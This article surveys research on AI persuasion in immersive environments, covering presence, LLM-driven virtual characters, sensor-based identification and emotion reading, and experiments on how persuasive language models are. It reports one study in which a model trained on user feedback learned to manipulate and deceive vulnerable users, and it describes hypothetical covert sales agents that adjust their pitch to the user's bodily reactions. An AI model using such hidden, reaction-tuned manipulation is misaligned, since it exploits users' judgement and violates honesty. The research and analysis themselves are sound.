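# AI persuasion and behavioural influence in immersive virtual environments

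## What immersion, presence and embodied AI agents are

AI persuasion in immersive virtual environments is the use of conversational software to change what people believe, want or do while they are inside a virtual or augmented world. The software usually appears as a character with a face, a body and a voice, and it may play a guide, a tutor, a companion or a seller. Researchers have shown headset wearers software-run characters for more than twenty years, but most followed a script. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let characters talk without a script, and companies have since begun to offer such characters to the public.

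Unlike a phone, a headset controls most of what its wearer sees and hears. It also has to track the wearer's movements to work, so it can both deliver a message and record how the wearer reacts. Experiments can test whether this makes people easier to influence. Interpreting them requires distinguishing things that people conflate in everyday speech, especially the device, the feeling it produces, and the character that speaks.

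### Virtual, augmented and merely annotated

Virtual reality (VR) replaces the user's surroundings with a computer-generated place, shown in stereo, and the view shifts as the user's head moves. Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual objects to the real surroundings, which stay visible. Mixed reality (MR) is not sharply distinct from AR, but the term usually means that the virtual objects also interact with the real surroundings, so that a virtual ball rolls off a real table. Extended reality (XR) covers all three. One device can offer more than one of these, since a VR headset with outward-facing cameras can show the room on its inner screens and place virtual objects in it.

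True AR requires a device to track its position relative to its surroundings, so that a virtual lamp stays on the desk while the wearer walks around it. Many products sold as smart glasses don't do this. Some show a map or a line of text that moves with the wearer's head, and others have no display and only play audio. The difference affects how a device can influence the wearer. Glasses without this tracking can recommend a restaurant, while AR could also place a friendly character at the restaurant's door or cover the sign of the place opposite.

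### Immersion as a property of equipment

The more careful writers in this field use "immersion" to mean how fully the equipment surrounds the senses and responds to the user's movements. In everyday talk, and in much writing about games, it means being absorbed. In *Is Consciousness First in Virtual Reality?*, Slater and Sanchez-Vives (2022) rank one system as more immersive than another if it can simulate everything the other offers, but not vice versa. Of two older headsets, they rank the Oculus Quest above the Oculus Go because the Quest tracks the head's position as well as its rotation, while the Go tracks only rotation. The Quest can therefore reproduce the experience of the Go, but the Go cannot reproduce that of the Quest. By the same reasoning, a headset ranks above a desktop computer because it could in principle show its wearer a virtual monitor and joystick.

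The ranking is only partial. A headset with a wide view and poor tracking cannot simulate one with a narrow view and good tracking, or vice versa, so neither is "more immersive" overall. Slater and Sanchez-Vives also say that a higher rank does not make a system better, only capable of a different kind of experience. This matters when reading the research because the phrase "virtual environment" also covers a great deal of work done on ordinary monitors, including studies in the online world Second Life, and the findings from that work concern on-screen environments.

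### Presence: being there, and believing one's eyes

Presence is what the user feels. In 2009 Mel Slater, a VR researcher, divided it into two illusions. Place illusion is the sensation of being in the place the system depicts. Plausibility is the sensation that the events there are really happening. The user knows throughout that the place and events are artificial, so neither illusion is a false belief.

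A virtual precipice shows how place illusion works. Stepping back from a drop is a deeply ingrained safety response. Users remember putting on the headset and can feel its weight, but Slater and Sanchez-Vives argue that this knowledge interferes little with what they perceive or how they react. The illusion depends on the ordinary rules that connect movement to perception, which psychologists call sensorimotor contingencies. Turning the head changes the view, and bending down reveals the underside of a table. If a user leans in to inspect an object and sees only pixels, the rule has failed and the illusion tends to break. Boredom does not break it. *A Separate Reality* (2022), a review from Slater's laboratory, points out that people can lose all interest in a real room and still feel that they are in it, and the same is true of a virtual room.

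The review illustrates plausibility with a metallic-looking cube that hangs in the air and suddenly drops. Most people would jump back to protect their feet, although only some pixels have changed colour. Slater's group says three things support this illusion: the environment responds to what the user does, some events refer to the user without being prompted, and, where the scene imitates real life, it matches what the user knows about such scenes. The second is easy to provide. In an experiment by Bergström and colleagues, summarised in *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, people watched a virtual string quartet, and plausibility was higher when the musicians occasionally looked towards them.

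The third is harder to meet because people's expectations differ. Doctors in a virtual consultation complained that they could not read the computer screen on their desk. Participants in a study of a bar fight over football objected that no football fan would drink in a bar with that décor. Yet in a program for people afraid of heights, a whale swimming between buildings did not break the illusion for anyone, so the illusion does not depend on realism as such. A virtual financial adviser might seem convincing to most customers but not to one who is an accountant.

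Slater argues that when both illusions hold, people tend to respond to virtual events as they would to real ones. This is the main reason to suspect that presence matters for persuasion, but it is far from proof. Accepting what a character says about a loan or a candidate involves judgement, and the definition of presence doesn't guarantee that presence affects judgement as it does reflexes, such as recoiling from a drop.

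Presence is also hard to measure. One survey of more than 1,200 papers, cited in *A Separate Reality*, found that 86% used subjective measures, mostly people's own reports. Slater showed the weakness of questionnaires in 2004 by asking people how "colourful" their previous day had been, a concept he had made up. They answered readily, and their answers correlated with other items on the form. A questionnaire about "being there" may likewise create the feeling it is meant to measure. Heart rate and skin conductance avoid this problem, but they only work in scenes that agitate people, so they are seldom useful for studying something like a chat with a virtual shop assistant.

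Slater's group used a different method, borrowed from research on colour vision. Participants first saw a scene at its highest settings, with realistic lighting, a wide view and a virtual body that moved as they did. The experimenters then lowered every setting and let participants choose improvements until the original sensation returned. Participants told to recover the feeling of place chose different improvements from those told to recover the feeling that events were real. This is decent evidence for two distinct illusions, though other studies have found them correlated or hard to separate.

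### Company: social presence, agents and avatars

Copresence is the sense of sharing a virtual place with others, and social presence is the sense of being with another mind. Many papers use the terms interchangeably, but a person can feel copresence with little social presence, as when they share a lift with somebody they hardly register as a person. One sign of copresence is that users keep a similar distance from virtual characters as they would from people. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, also changes with how near a character stands.

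In another example of social presence, Slater's group recreated a 1983 Dire Straits concert, filled the theatre with a simulated audience and asked 20 people in a pilot study to write about the experience. About half described things that the software did not contain. Some women wrote of men who stared at them and looked away when caught, a result for which one of the group's terms is "nightmare". Nobody had programmed the audience to stare, although a member might glance at a participant momentarily by chance, so the participants had imagined the attention and the intentions behind it.

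An embodied agent is a character with a visible body or face that software controls. An avatar is a virtual body that a person controls. Users who look down and see an avatar moving as they move often come to feel that it is their own body, an illusion known as body ownership. Researchers use the two terms loosely, and engineers often call any humanlike figure an "avatar", whether a person or software controls it. Some characters are hybrids. For example, a person may speak while an algorithm generates the gestures and facial expressions. *A Separate Reality* argues that copresence can arise with any mix of human and software control, provided the character behaves as people expect.

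Users also cannot rely on a character's appearance to tell whether a person or an AI controls it. Meta warns that characters run by language models on Horizon Worlds, its platform of user-built virtual places, "may appear similar to other characters". Users there may need a label to tell the difference.

### How a language-model agent speaks in VR

A talking agent is a chain of separate programs. *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a virtual counsellor built at Drexel University to test which of its behaviours make it seem empathic. The counsellor sits across a table from the user in a small virtual office and asks moderately personal questions.

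The headset's microphone first streams audio over the network to the agent software. A voice-activity detector picks out the stretches in which the user is speaking. A speech-recognition model turns these into provisional text and then a final transcript. The system treats only the final transcript as a completed turn.

The software then sends the user's words, the recent conversation, the current study question and a set of written instructions to a language model, in this case GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model returns a short reply and one follow-up question. Ordinary program code fixes the number of follow-ups, the move from one topic to the next, the time limit and the goodbye, which keeps the model from changing the experiment.

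A speech synthesiser then turns the reply into a voice, and lip-sync software maps the sounds to mouth shapes on the counsellor's face. The rest of the body follows a looped animation of someone sitting. In some sessions, a parallel process also used the headset's face and head tracking to make the counsellor copy the user's expressions, head tilts and slouching. When the counsellor stops talking, the system goes back to listening.

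Each stage waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. Over 12 logged turns, Gomez and colleagues measured a mean of 1.54 seconds between the final transcript and the start of the reply. The user's actual wait was longer, because the measurement began only after the speech recogniser had marked the user's turn as finished. Waiting too long to do this makes the agent seem slow, but waiting too briefly makes it interrupt users who pause to think. Several participants complained of such interruptions, one of them of being "cut-off mid sentence multiple times". Newer models that take in and produce speech directly, without text stages, respond faster, so the figure describes one common design rather than a limit on all agents.

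The written instructions are the part of the pipeline most relevant to influence. The Drexel team produced a warm counsellor and a businesslike one from the same pipeline by rewording the instructions. An operator could also use them to make a counsellor recommend a product, and the user, who hears only the voice, would have no direct way of knowing that the recommendation was instructed.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

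Suppose a fitness company runs an embodied coach in VR and wants users to buy a yearly plan. The coach might explain what the plan includes, state its price and argue that regular training works better than occasional training. This is persuasion, an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force. It is still persuasion if the argument is one-sided, as sales talk usually is.

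Now suppose the coach waits until the headset's sensors detect signs of exhaustion and self-doubt, then makes its offer in a tone of personal concern. This is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often because it is hidden. If the company withheld a user's training records until the user paid, that would be coercion, which works by threat or force and leaves a person no acceptable alternative.

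These are working definitions, and philosophers dispute where manipulation begins. The categories also overlap, since a spoken attempt at persuasion can also be manipulative. An experiment that finds changed opinions therefore shows that influence occurred, but not that it was illegitimate; judging that requires examining the means of influence. Influence can also occur without a message, as when the designer of a virtual shop moves a shelf closer to the entrance, and this too can respect or exploit a customer's judgement.

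### Where people can meet such agents in late 2026

Horizon Worlds is the clearest example of language-model characters in a consumer virtual world. Meta's *Meet the Newest GenAI Tools* describes how the company released voices without bodies first and fully embodied characters later. In September 2025 Meta opened the character tool to all creators on the platform, though only adults in the United States could talk to the characters, according to UploadVR's *Horizon Worlds Creators Can Now Add Scriptable Conversational AI NPCs* (2025). Meta (2025) also said that time spent in Citadel, a popular world, rose by nearly 15% after AI-generated characters replaced scripted ones. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and novelty could explain part of the rise. The figure also measures only how long people stayed, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

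Since then, Meta has been moving much of Horizon Worlds from headsets to phones. In March 2026 it decided to make the platform mobile-only, then partly reversed itself within days and kept VR access for older worlds (Luna, 2026, *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*). In September the company confirmed that Worlds would largely move to a new phone app, Horizon Create. An AI character on a phone is still an embodied agent, but the setting is no longer immersive in the strict sense.

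Among Meta's devices, the Quest 3 and 3S headsets do meet that standard, and they will keep receiving new features. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* that the Quest Pro, whose face tracking the Drexel counsellor relied on, will get its last system update by March 2027. Its lighter successor is the Meta VR Glasses, which weigh about 100 grams and connect by wire to a pocket unit that provides power and computing. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* that the glasses will launch in spring 2027 at $1,300. Wearers will control them with their eyes and fingers and talk to Meta's AI agent, so the glasses will be an immersive device with a built-in assistant, whether or not the assistant has a body.

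Snap's Specs are true AR glasses. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) lists AI assistance first among their purposes, and GadgetBond's *Snap begins shipping $2,195 SPECS AR glasses* (2026) reports that the first pre-order customers were receiving them in early December. Popa's *Snap launches its AR glasses at $2,195 as a consumer product* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as suppliers of the AI and gives a field of view of 51 degrees. Virtual objects therefore appear only in the middle of the wearer's view, with the real world visible around them, so Specs surround the senses far less than a VR headset does.

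Most other AI eyewear is not immersive. The Meta Ray-Ban Display shows directions and video calls on a small screen in the lens. Samsung's first glasses with Google's Gemini assistant have no display. They go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December, according to ケータイ Watch's *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026). Keverenge (2026), in *Samsung’s first Android XR smart glasses finally have a launch window*, reports that they have cameras, microphones and speakers, and that a phone does the heavier computing. Glasses like these can observe much of the wearer's day but can respond only by voice.

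## How sensing and influence form a feedback loop

A device that observes its wearer and also controls part of what the wearer sees and hears can use the observations to decide what to present next. Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who built an early augmented-reality system at a US Air Force laboratory in the 1990s, has warned about this combination for several years under the name "the AI manipulation problem". As Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, describes it, the problem arises when an AI system takes four steps:

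1. It tries to influence a particular user.
2. It detects how the user reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to suit the reaction.
4. It repeats the first three steps to get closer to its objective.

The feedback loop doesn't require a headset. In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg applies the same steps to conversational software in general, where the user's words supply most of the feedback. An immersive device would add unintended feedback, such as a glance or a change in posture, and would let the system respond by changing the scene as well as by talking.

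### The thermostat and the coffeehouse

Rosenberg takes his model from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system towards a target. His example is a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual one, and the thermostat turns the heater on when the house is too cold and off when it is too warm. This cycle keeps the house near the target temperature without any information about the weather.

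In *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion*, Rosenberg (2023) compares AI persuasion to a thermostat controlling a house's temperature. The user corresponds to the house, the headset's sensors to the thermometer, and AI agents to the thermostat. The temperature setting corresponds to the agenda of a third party, such as a company trying to sell a car or a state trying to spread propaganda.

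His main example is set in a coffeehouse. A user is wearing AR glasses that track where the user is looking, and the system adds a photorealistic couple to a nearby table while the user is looking elsewhere. The couple chat about nothing in particular until the user's gaze or a slight smile shows that the user has begun to listen. The system's records show that the user wants a new car, and a carmaker has paid for access to the user, so the couple start praising the car they just bought. If the user shows more interest when they mention the engine, they talk more about performance. If the user's attention fades when they get to the sound system, they change the subject. The user never says a word to them and may believe that the conversation is real.

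An earlier version of the story, from 2023, is set in a virtual coffeehouse and would be easier to build. Software draws everyone in a virtual room, so one more couple would not stand out. In AR, the couple would have to look solid next to real customers and sit convincingly on real chairs. Glasses with a narrow field of view, such as Snap's Specs, would also cut them off whenever the wearer turned slightly away.

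The comparison with a thermostat is useful, but it makes influencing a person look easier than it is. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but no sensor measures a wish to buy a car, so the system has to infer it from signs. A heater also has a known effect on a room, whereas nobody knows in advance how a particular listener will respond to a remark about horsepower, and the listener can also become suspicious.

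The signals are ambiguous. In the 2023 version, the system interprets widening pupils as interest in horsepower and rising blood pressure as dislike of self-driving features. But both can accompany any excitement, pleasant or unpleasant, and pupils also widen when the scene gets darker. In the 2026 version, the user's pupils might contract when the couple say something provocative. Before acting on a signal, a real system would have to learn what it means, probably for each user.

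### The loop in symbols

A little notation helps to separate the places where such a loop can fail. Let $s_t$ be the user's state at turn $t$, meaning what the user believes, wants and feels about the subject. The system cannot observe this directly. It has sensor data $y_t$, a history $h_t$ of earlier messages and reactions, and a goal $g$. In one turn, three things happen:

$$\hat{s}_t = E(y_t, h_t)$$

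$$m_t = C(\hat{s}_t, g, h_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} = R(s_t, m_t)$$

The estimator $E$ turns the sensor data and the history into a guess, $\hat{s}_t$, about the user's state. The rule $C$ uses that guess, the goal and the history to choose a message $m_t$, which could be a sentence, a smile or a change in the lighting. The user's response, $R$, produces a new state. The next turn starts with new sensor data from that state and a history that now includes the message and the response.

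A weakness in any one function can make the system fail. If $E$ is poor, the system misreads the user. If $E$ is good but $C$ is poor, the system detects the frown but has no better message to offer. Even a perfect reading of the user's state won't help if no available message changes that state much.

The notation also distinguishes a feedback loop from ordinary targeting. An advertiser that picks a message from an old profile and never looks at the reaction applies $C$ only once. A loop must respond to the reaction. The system can change its next sentence during a conversation, or its operator can change the rule $C$ itself between conversations, after seeing what worked on thousands of people. Rosenberg worries about both, particularly on platforms that record which tactics work on which user.

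The loop is not manipulative in itself. A virtual tutor that detects confusion and tries another explanation follows the same equations. The coffeehouse couple are manipulative because the user doesn't know that the conversation is staged, that somebody paid for it, or that the user's reactions are steering it.

### What headsets and glasses record

VR headsets typically measure the position and orientation of the head and both hands between 60 and 144 times a second. Users cannot opt out of this basic data stream, and many devices record much more. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 pairs of glasses and AR headsets that researchers use, and *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 papers on the privacy of movement data in XR. Together they cover the main signals these devices record.

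| Signal | How devices measure it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Head and hand movement | Motion sensors, cameras, hand-held controllers | Nearly all VR headsets; most glasses measure only the head |
| Gaze, blinks and pupil size | Cameras pointed at the eyes | HoloLens 2, Magic Leap, Meta's Aria research glasses |
| Facial movement | Inward-facing cameras, infrared or optical sensors | Quest Pro, OCOSense glasses |
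| Voice | Microphones | Almost all devices |
| Heart rate | A light sensor against the skin | Aria Gen 2 |
| Surroundings | Outward-facing cameras, sometimes depth sensors | Almost all devices |

Research devices have the richest sets of sensors. Among consumer products, the outgoing Quest Pro tracks the eyes and face, while the Quest 3 and 3S track neither. Eye tracking will probably spread again with Meta's eye-controlled VR glasses. Rosenberg expected future headsets to measure blood pressure, which steers the couple's conversation in his first coffeehouse scenario.

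Who receives the data matters as much as what the device records. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that the device's maker can see the raw stream before any privacy software processes it. App developers may get only selected channels, and other users see an avatar's movements but can still recover some of the original motion from them. A company that runs the headset, the virtual world and the agent could therefore use all of this data in one feedback loop, while a brand that rents a character in another company's world might get little more than a transcript.

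### Recognising a person

Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, showed that head and hand movements can identify a person. They used recordings from Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. Players had uploaded the recordings to a public leaderboard so that others could check their scores. The team trained a model on about five minutes of movement from each of 55,541 people, then tested whether it could identify the player in recordings from other sessions. It identified the correct player 94.33% of the time with 100 seconds of movement, 73.20% with ten seconds and about 48% with two seconds.

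Previous studies had covered at most 511 people, few enough to tell most of them apart by height and arm length. In the larger group, such fixed measurements supplied only about 23% of the information the model used, and nearly all the rest came from how people moved. Practice made players easier to recognise, presumably because experienced players repeat their movements more exactly. The model identified players with 100 or more recordings over 99.5% of the time.

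Beat Saber suits this kind of work unusually well because everyone responds to the same blocks. Conversation is a harder test and more relevant to talking agents. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 183 students who met in VR for class discussions and building tasks, for about half an hour a week over eight weeks. A model trained on part of every session and tested on the rest identified all 183 students. When it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, it identified 49% from about five minutes of recording, which is about 90 times better than chance, and 78% from both full sessions. Accuracy fell as the gap between the training and test recordings grew, but slowly enough that the researchers expect identification to remain possible after many months.

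Later work confirms that the method is powerful but depends on conditions. In *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of model on 71 people who played different chapters of the adventure game Half-Life: Alyx on two different days. All the models improved with longer recordings, but their performance differed widely. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did worst, probably because the dataset was small. They also summarise a field study by Liebers and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, and work in which Rack and colleagues recognised people across five games 78.5% of the time.

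Other sensors can also help identify users. *BehaVR* (2023) describes a system that used body movement, gaze, hand joints and facial expressions to identify people trying 20 popular VR apps, with up to 100% accuracy for many of the apps. Face and body data identified people better than eye and hand data. But the dataset had only around 400 recordings, or about 20 per app, so the system had to distinguish between few people. This is a general problem in the field. Ibragimov and colleagues note that 50% accuracy is no better than guessing with two candidates but remarkable with 55,000, yet they found only one paper that tested how accuracy changes with group size.

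Recognising a user helps a persuasive system mainly by connecting sessions. If someone returns under a new name, the operator can reattach their old history $h_t$, including which arguments worked last time. A platform where people log in doesn't need movement data for this, but an outsider might, such as a company that operates characters in several virtual worlds. In either case, knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they feel or which argument would persuade them now.

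### Guessing traits

People's movements also carry some information about what sort of people they are. In a second study of Beat Saber players, *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 people and tried to predict their answers from their head and hand movements. They turned 50 attributes into two-way choices, such as older or younger, and balanced the groups so that guessing would be right half the time. Rosenberg is a co-author of both studies.

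Using up to 100 recordings per person, the models correctly predicted country for 82% of people, age for 78%, income for 69%, sex for 63% and political orientation for 58%. The team counted 41 of the 50 attributes as predictable. With a single recording, accuracy fell to 65% for age, 55% for income and 52% for political orientation. Each test involved only 60 to 140 people, and for attributes like age the researchers usually left out people near the middle, which makes prediction easier.

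The result for politics needs particular caution because targeted political messages are one of the uses the study warns about. It was the weakest of the 41, just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with 50 tests, two or three attributes would be expected to cross that threshold by chance. The models may also have inferred some traits from others. Older people are more likely to be married, so a model that detects age will also predict marriage fairly well. An advertiser may not care why a guess is right, but a correlation found in this survey of Beat Saber players, over 80% of whom were male, may not hold for other people.

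The evidence for predicting personality is even more limited. *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded people's eye movements for 20 seconds as they browsed their Facebook feeds. The predictions were acceptable for extraversion and conscientiousness and weaker for other traits. People's eye movements may be quite different when they walk through a virtual shop.

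### Reading an emotion

Identity is relatively easy to infer because it doesn't change and the right answer is known. Emotions are harder because they change by the minute, come in mixtures, and look different from one person to the next. To train a model to recognise them, researchers usually have to ask people what they felt and trust the answer.

The most informative recent test for head-worn devices comes from ETH Zurich. In *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) put Meta's Aria glasses on 43 people, mostly students in their twenties, along with separate sensors for heart activity, breathing and sweat. The participants watched nine short film clips chosen to provoke particular emotions, then did seven activities, including playing Jenga, eating bad-tasting jelly beans, writing to somebody they had lost, and playing a Slenderman horror game. After each one, they divided 100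 points among eight emotions and "neutral".

The team then predicted the strongest emotion felt by people who were not in the model's training data. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the true cases of an emotion and raises fewer false alarms. Data from the glasses alone gave 0.46, against 0.11 for random guesses. The score was 0.74, against 0.59, for the simpler task of telling high from low on how aroused, how pleasant and how in control a person felt. For personality it was 0.57, against 0.53, a difference that means little with 43 people.

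The glasses pick up some information about emotion, and they did better than the chest belt and finger sensors, which scored 0.24 on the nine-way task. But the glasses' scores varied widely by emotion. They scored 0.65 for disgust and 0.55 for fear, while excitement, which a seller would probably care about more than disgust, scored 0.12, below the random baseline for that emotion.

Head motion was the most useful single signal, scoring 0.44 by itself, but the model may have been partly recognising the activity. Someone pulling blocks from a Jenga tower moves differently from someone writing a letter, and if most people enjoy Jenga, a model can predict "amused" without detecting any amusement. Jammot and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they also report that head motion worked better for the film clips, where everybody sat and watched, so the activity cannot be the whole explanation.

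Some of the signals Rosenberg warns about did poorly in the Zurich data. He says that AI can read "micro-expressions", facial movements too faint or fast for people to notice. Micro-expressions around the eyes scored 0.14 and the glasses' pulse sensor 0.12, both close to chance, while pupil size reached 0.34. The test put micro-expressions at some disadvantage because the researchers averaged them over a whole clip or activity, which would hide a fleeting expression. Still, a system that detects a facial movement does not necessarily identify what the person feels.

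VR headsets also make emotions harder to detect because they cover much of the face. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (2026) explains that ordinary camera methods need the eyes, eyebrows and forehead to tell surprise from fear or anger from disgust. The study's method combines video of the lower face with electrodes on the muscles beneath the headset. Cameras inside the headset can also recover part of what it hides, but this too requires an unusual device.

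Accuracy may well improve with more data. The dataset covered only 43 people, and the neural networks the Zurich team tried did worse than simpler methods, which often happens when data are scarce. But even accurate predictions of this kind would be too coarse for Rosenberg's couple. Each one covered a whole clip or activity lasting between about 48 seconds and six minutes, while the couple need to know how the user felt about the last sentence. They also need to know what the feeling was about, since a user who looks annoyed may dislike the car, the couple or the coffee.

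The information that would be most useful to a persuasive agent is among the least studied. Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on extracting private information from XR movement data. Of these, 49 dealt with recognising people, seven with emotions or mental states such as stress and attention, and three with intentions and preferences. Some papers covered more than one of these topics.

### What a better reading is worth

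Suppose a virtual salesperson has two arguments for a gym membership, one about health (A) and one about saving money (B). Half of the customers respond better to A and half to B. The argument that suits the customer succeeds 30% of the time, and the other succeeds 10% of the time. The salesperson gets one attempt per customer.

If the salesperson always uses argument A, half of the customers hear the right argument and half the wrong one, so the success rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. With perfect sensing, every customer hears the right one, and the rate is 30%. With a sensor that is right 70% of the time, the rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%. The imperfect sensor adds four percentage points, compared with ten for perfect sensing, and a sensor that is right half the time adds none.

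These gains depend on how much customers differ, as a few other invented cases show. The sensor column assumes that the salesperson always follows the sensor reading.

| Customers | Best fixed argument | Sensor right 70% of the time | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half respond to A, half to B | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| 80% respond to A, 20% to B | 26% | 24% | 30% |
| Everyone responds to A | 30% | 24% | 30% |
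| Both arguments succeed with 20% of everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The gain from sensing disappears if people respond alike. If everyone prefers A, the operator needs to discover that only once, and after that a sensor can only introduce mistakes. Even if one customer in five prefers B, sticking with A is right 80% of the time, so following a sensor that is right 70% of the time does worse. A well-designed system would ignore the sensor unless it was right more than 80% of the time.

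Sensing is most valuable when an agent has few chances to persuade, for example because the customer is about to walk away. If the salesperson can try both arguments on everyone, and a failed first argument doesn't spoil the second, the success rate is 37% whichever comes first, because the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. In a long chat, a customer may also say "that's too expensive", which gives the agent better information than most pupil measurements could.

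The 70% in the example is assumed. It falls within the accuracy range of Nair and colleagues' two-way guesses about traits, but knowing someone's age or income helps here only if it predicts which argument will work. Measuring the size of the effect on real people requires experiments that compare tailored messages with good fixed ones.

### Where the agent has the advantage

Rosenberg's case doesn't rest on sensors alone. Rosenberg lists seven asymmetries between a user and an AI agent that represents somebody else:

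- **Familiarity:** the agent may have a detailed profile of the user, who knows nothing comparable about the agent.
- **Emotion:** the agent may read the user's feelings, while its own smiles and sighs are a performance.
- **Continuity:** the platform learns from every encounter, while the user may think that each new character is a stranger.
- **Information:** the agent can draw on more facts than the user could check during a conversation.
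- **Strategy:** operators can train the agent in sales, negotiation and the known biases of human judgement.
- **Intelligence:** the agent may reason and plan better than the user.
- **Authority:** users who believe that an agent is cleverer than they are may defer to it.

Several of these asymmetries also exist between people. A car dealer usually knows more about cars than the customer and has more practice at haggling. Continuity is more distinctive of virtual worlds. A customer who distrusts one dealer can go to another, but in a virtual world the next dealer could have a new face and voice but the same records. The emotional asymmetry also depends only partly on the sensors. Even if the agent reads the user badly, the user learns from its face only what its operator wants to show.

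The advantages listed above are reasons someone might expect AI agents to persuade well, but they don't establish how large the effect is. A profile may contain nothing relevant to the decision at hand, and a user who knows that the agent works for a seller may discount everything it says.

### Which links researchers have tested

Researchers have tested the parts of Rosenberg's loop very unevenly. Many experiments have measured whether AI systems can change people's minds, mostly through text. Detection works well for identity, at least under favourable conditions, but much less well for emotion. One experiment has used heart rate and pupil size to adjust to people's reactions. The next section describes it alongside studies of tailored conversation.

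There is also evidence of slower adjustment, in which a system changes its habits after many conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports a text-based study in which a language model learned by trial and error to earn approval from simulated users. Some of those users gave good ratings to replies that were bad for them, for instance because the replies were flattering or the harm would come later. The model could learn to target such users with manipulation even when they were a very small fraction of the total. Rewarding an agent for pleasing people can therefore make it manipulative even if nobody intends that. However, the users were simulated, and the paper describes their feedback as realistic for certain minorities of users, not for people in general.

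Rosenberg cites experiments on individual ingredients of the loop, such as an agent that copies a user's gestures. For the loop as a whole, he offers the thermostat model, the coffeehouse, and *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film in which each member of a family in a restaurant sees a different virtual waiter. From these he concludes that the loop could become a form of targeted manipulation with "unprecedented levels of effectiveness", and he wants regulators to ban such loops before they spread. The loop's design does not guarantee this forecast, because a system can complete all four steps and still gain very little, as the gym salesperson does when customers are much alike or the sensor is poor.

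## How conversation persuades and what adapting it to the person adds

An agent that reads its user well must also say something persuasive, which language models are good at. Researchers have measured their effect on tens of thousands of people, almost all of whom were typing in a chat window. A character in a headset talks aloud, usually in short turns. The text results show what the software behind such a character can do, but its effect in VR could be larger or smaller.

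### Against people with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with people who earned bonuses for persuading. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and the quiz takers did not know which.

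When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Both figures include answers that people would have given anyway. Those working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so they chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Claude also helped more when it argued for the right answer, raising accuracy to 82.4%, compared with 78.0% for humans.

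Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points at the start of the quiz and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it misled people more often.

Newer models have since outperformed human experts at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat about it in text for a median of 14 minutes, and rate it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary participants shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models shifted them by about 13. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of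 a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Most of this influence faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared by a follow-up four and a half months later.

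### Why the models win, and what speech might change

The models' advantage over experts seems to come from how much information they supply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and the total number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

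An earlier study had a similar result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than instructing it to tell stories or reframe the issue in moral terms. It also made the models less truthful. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%.

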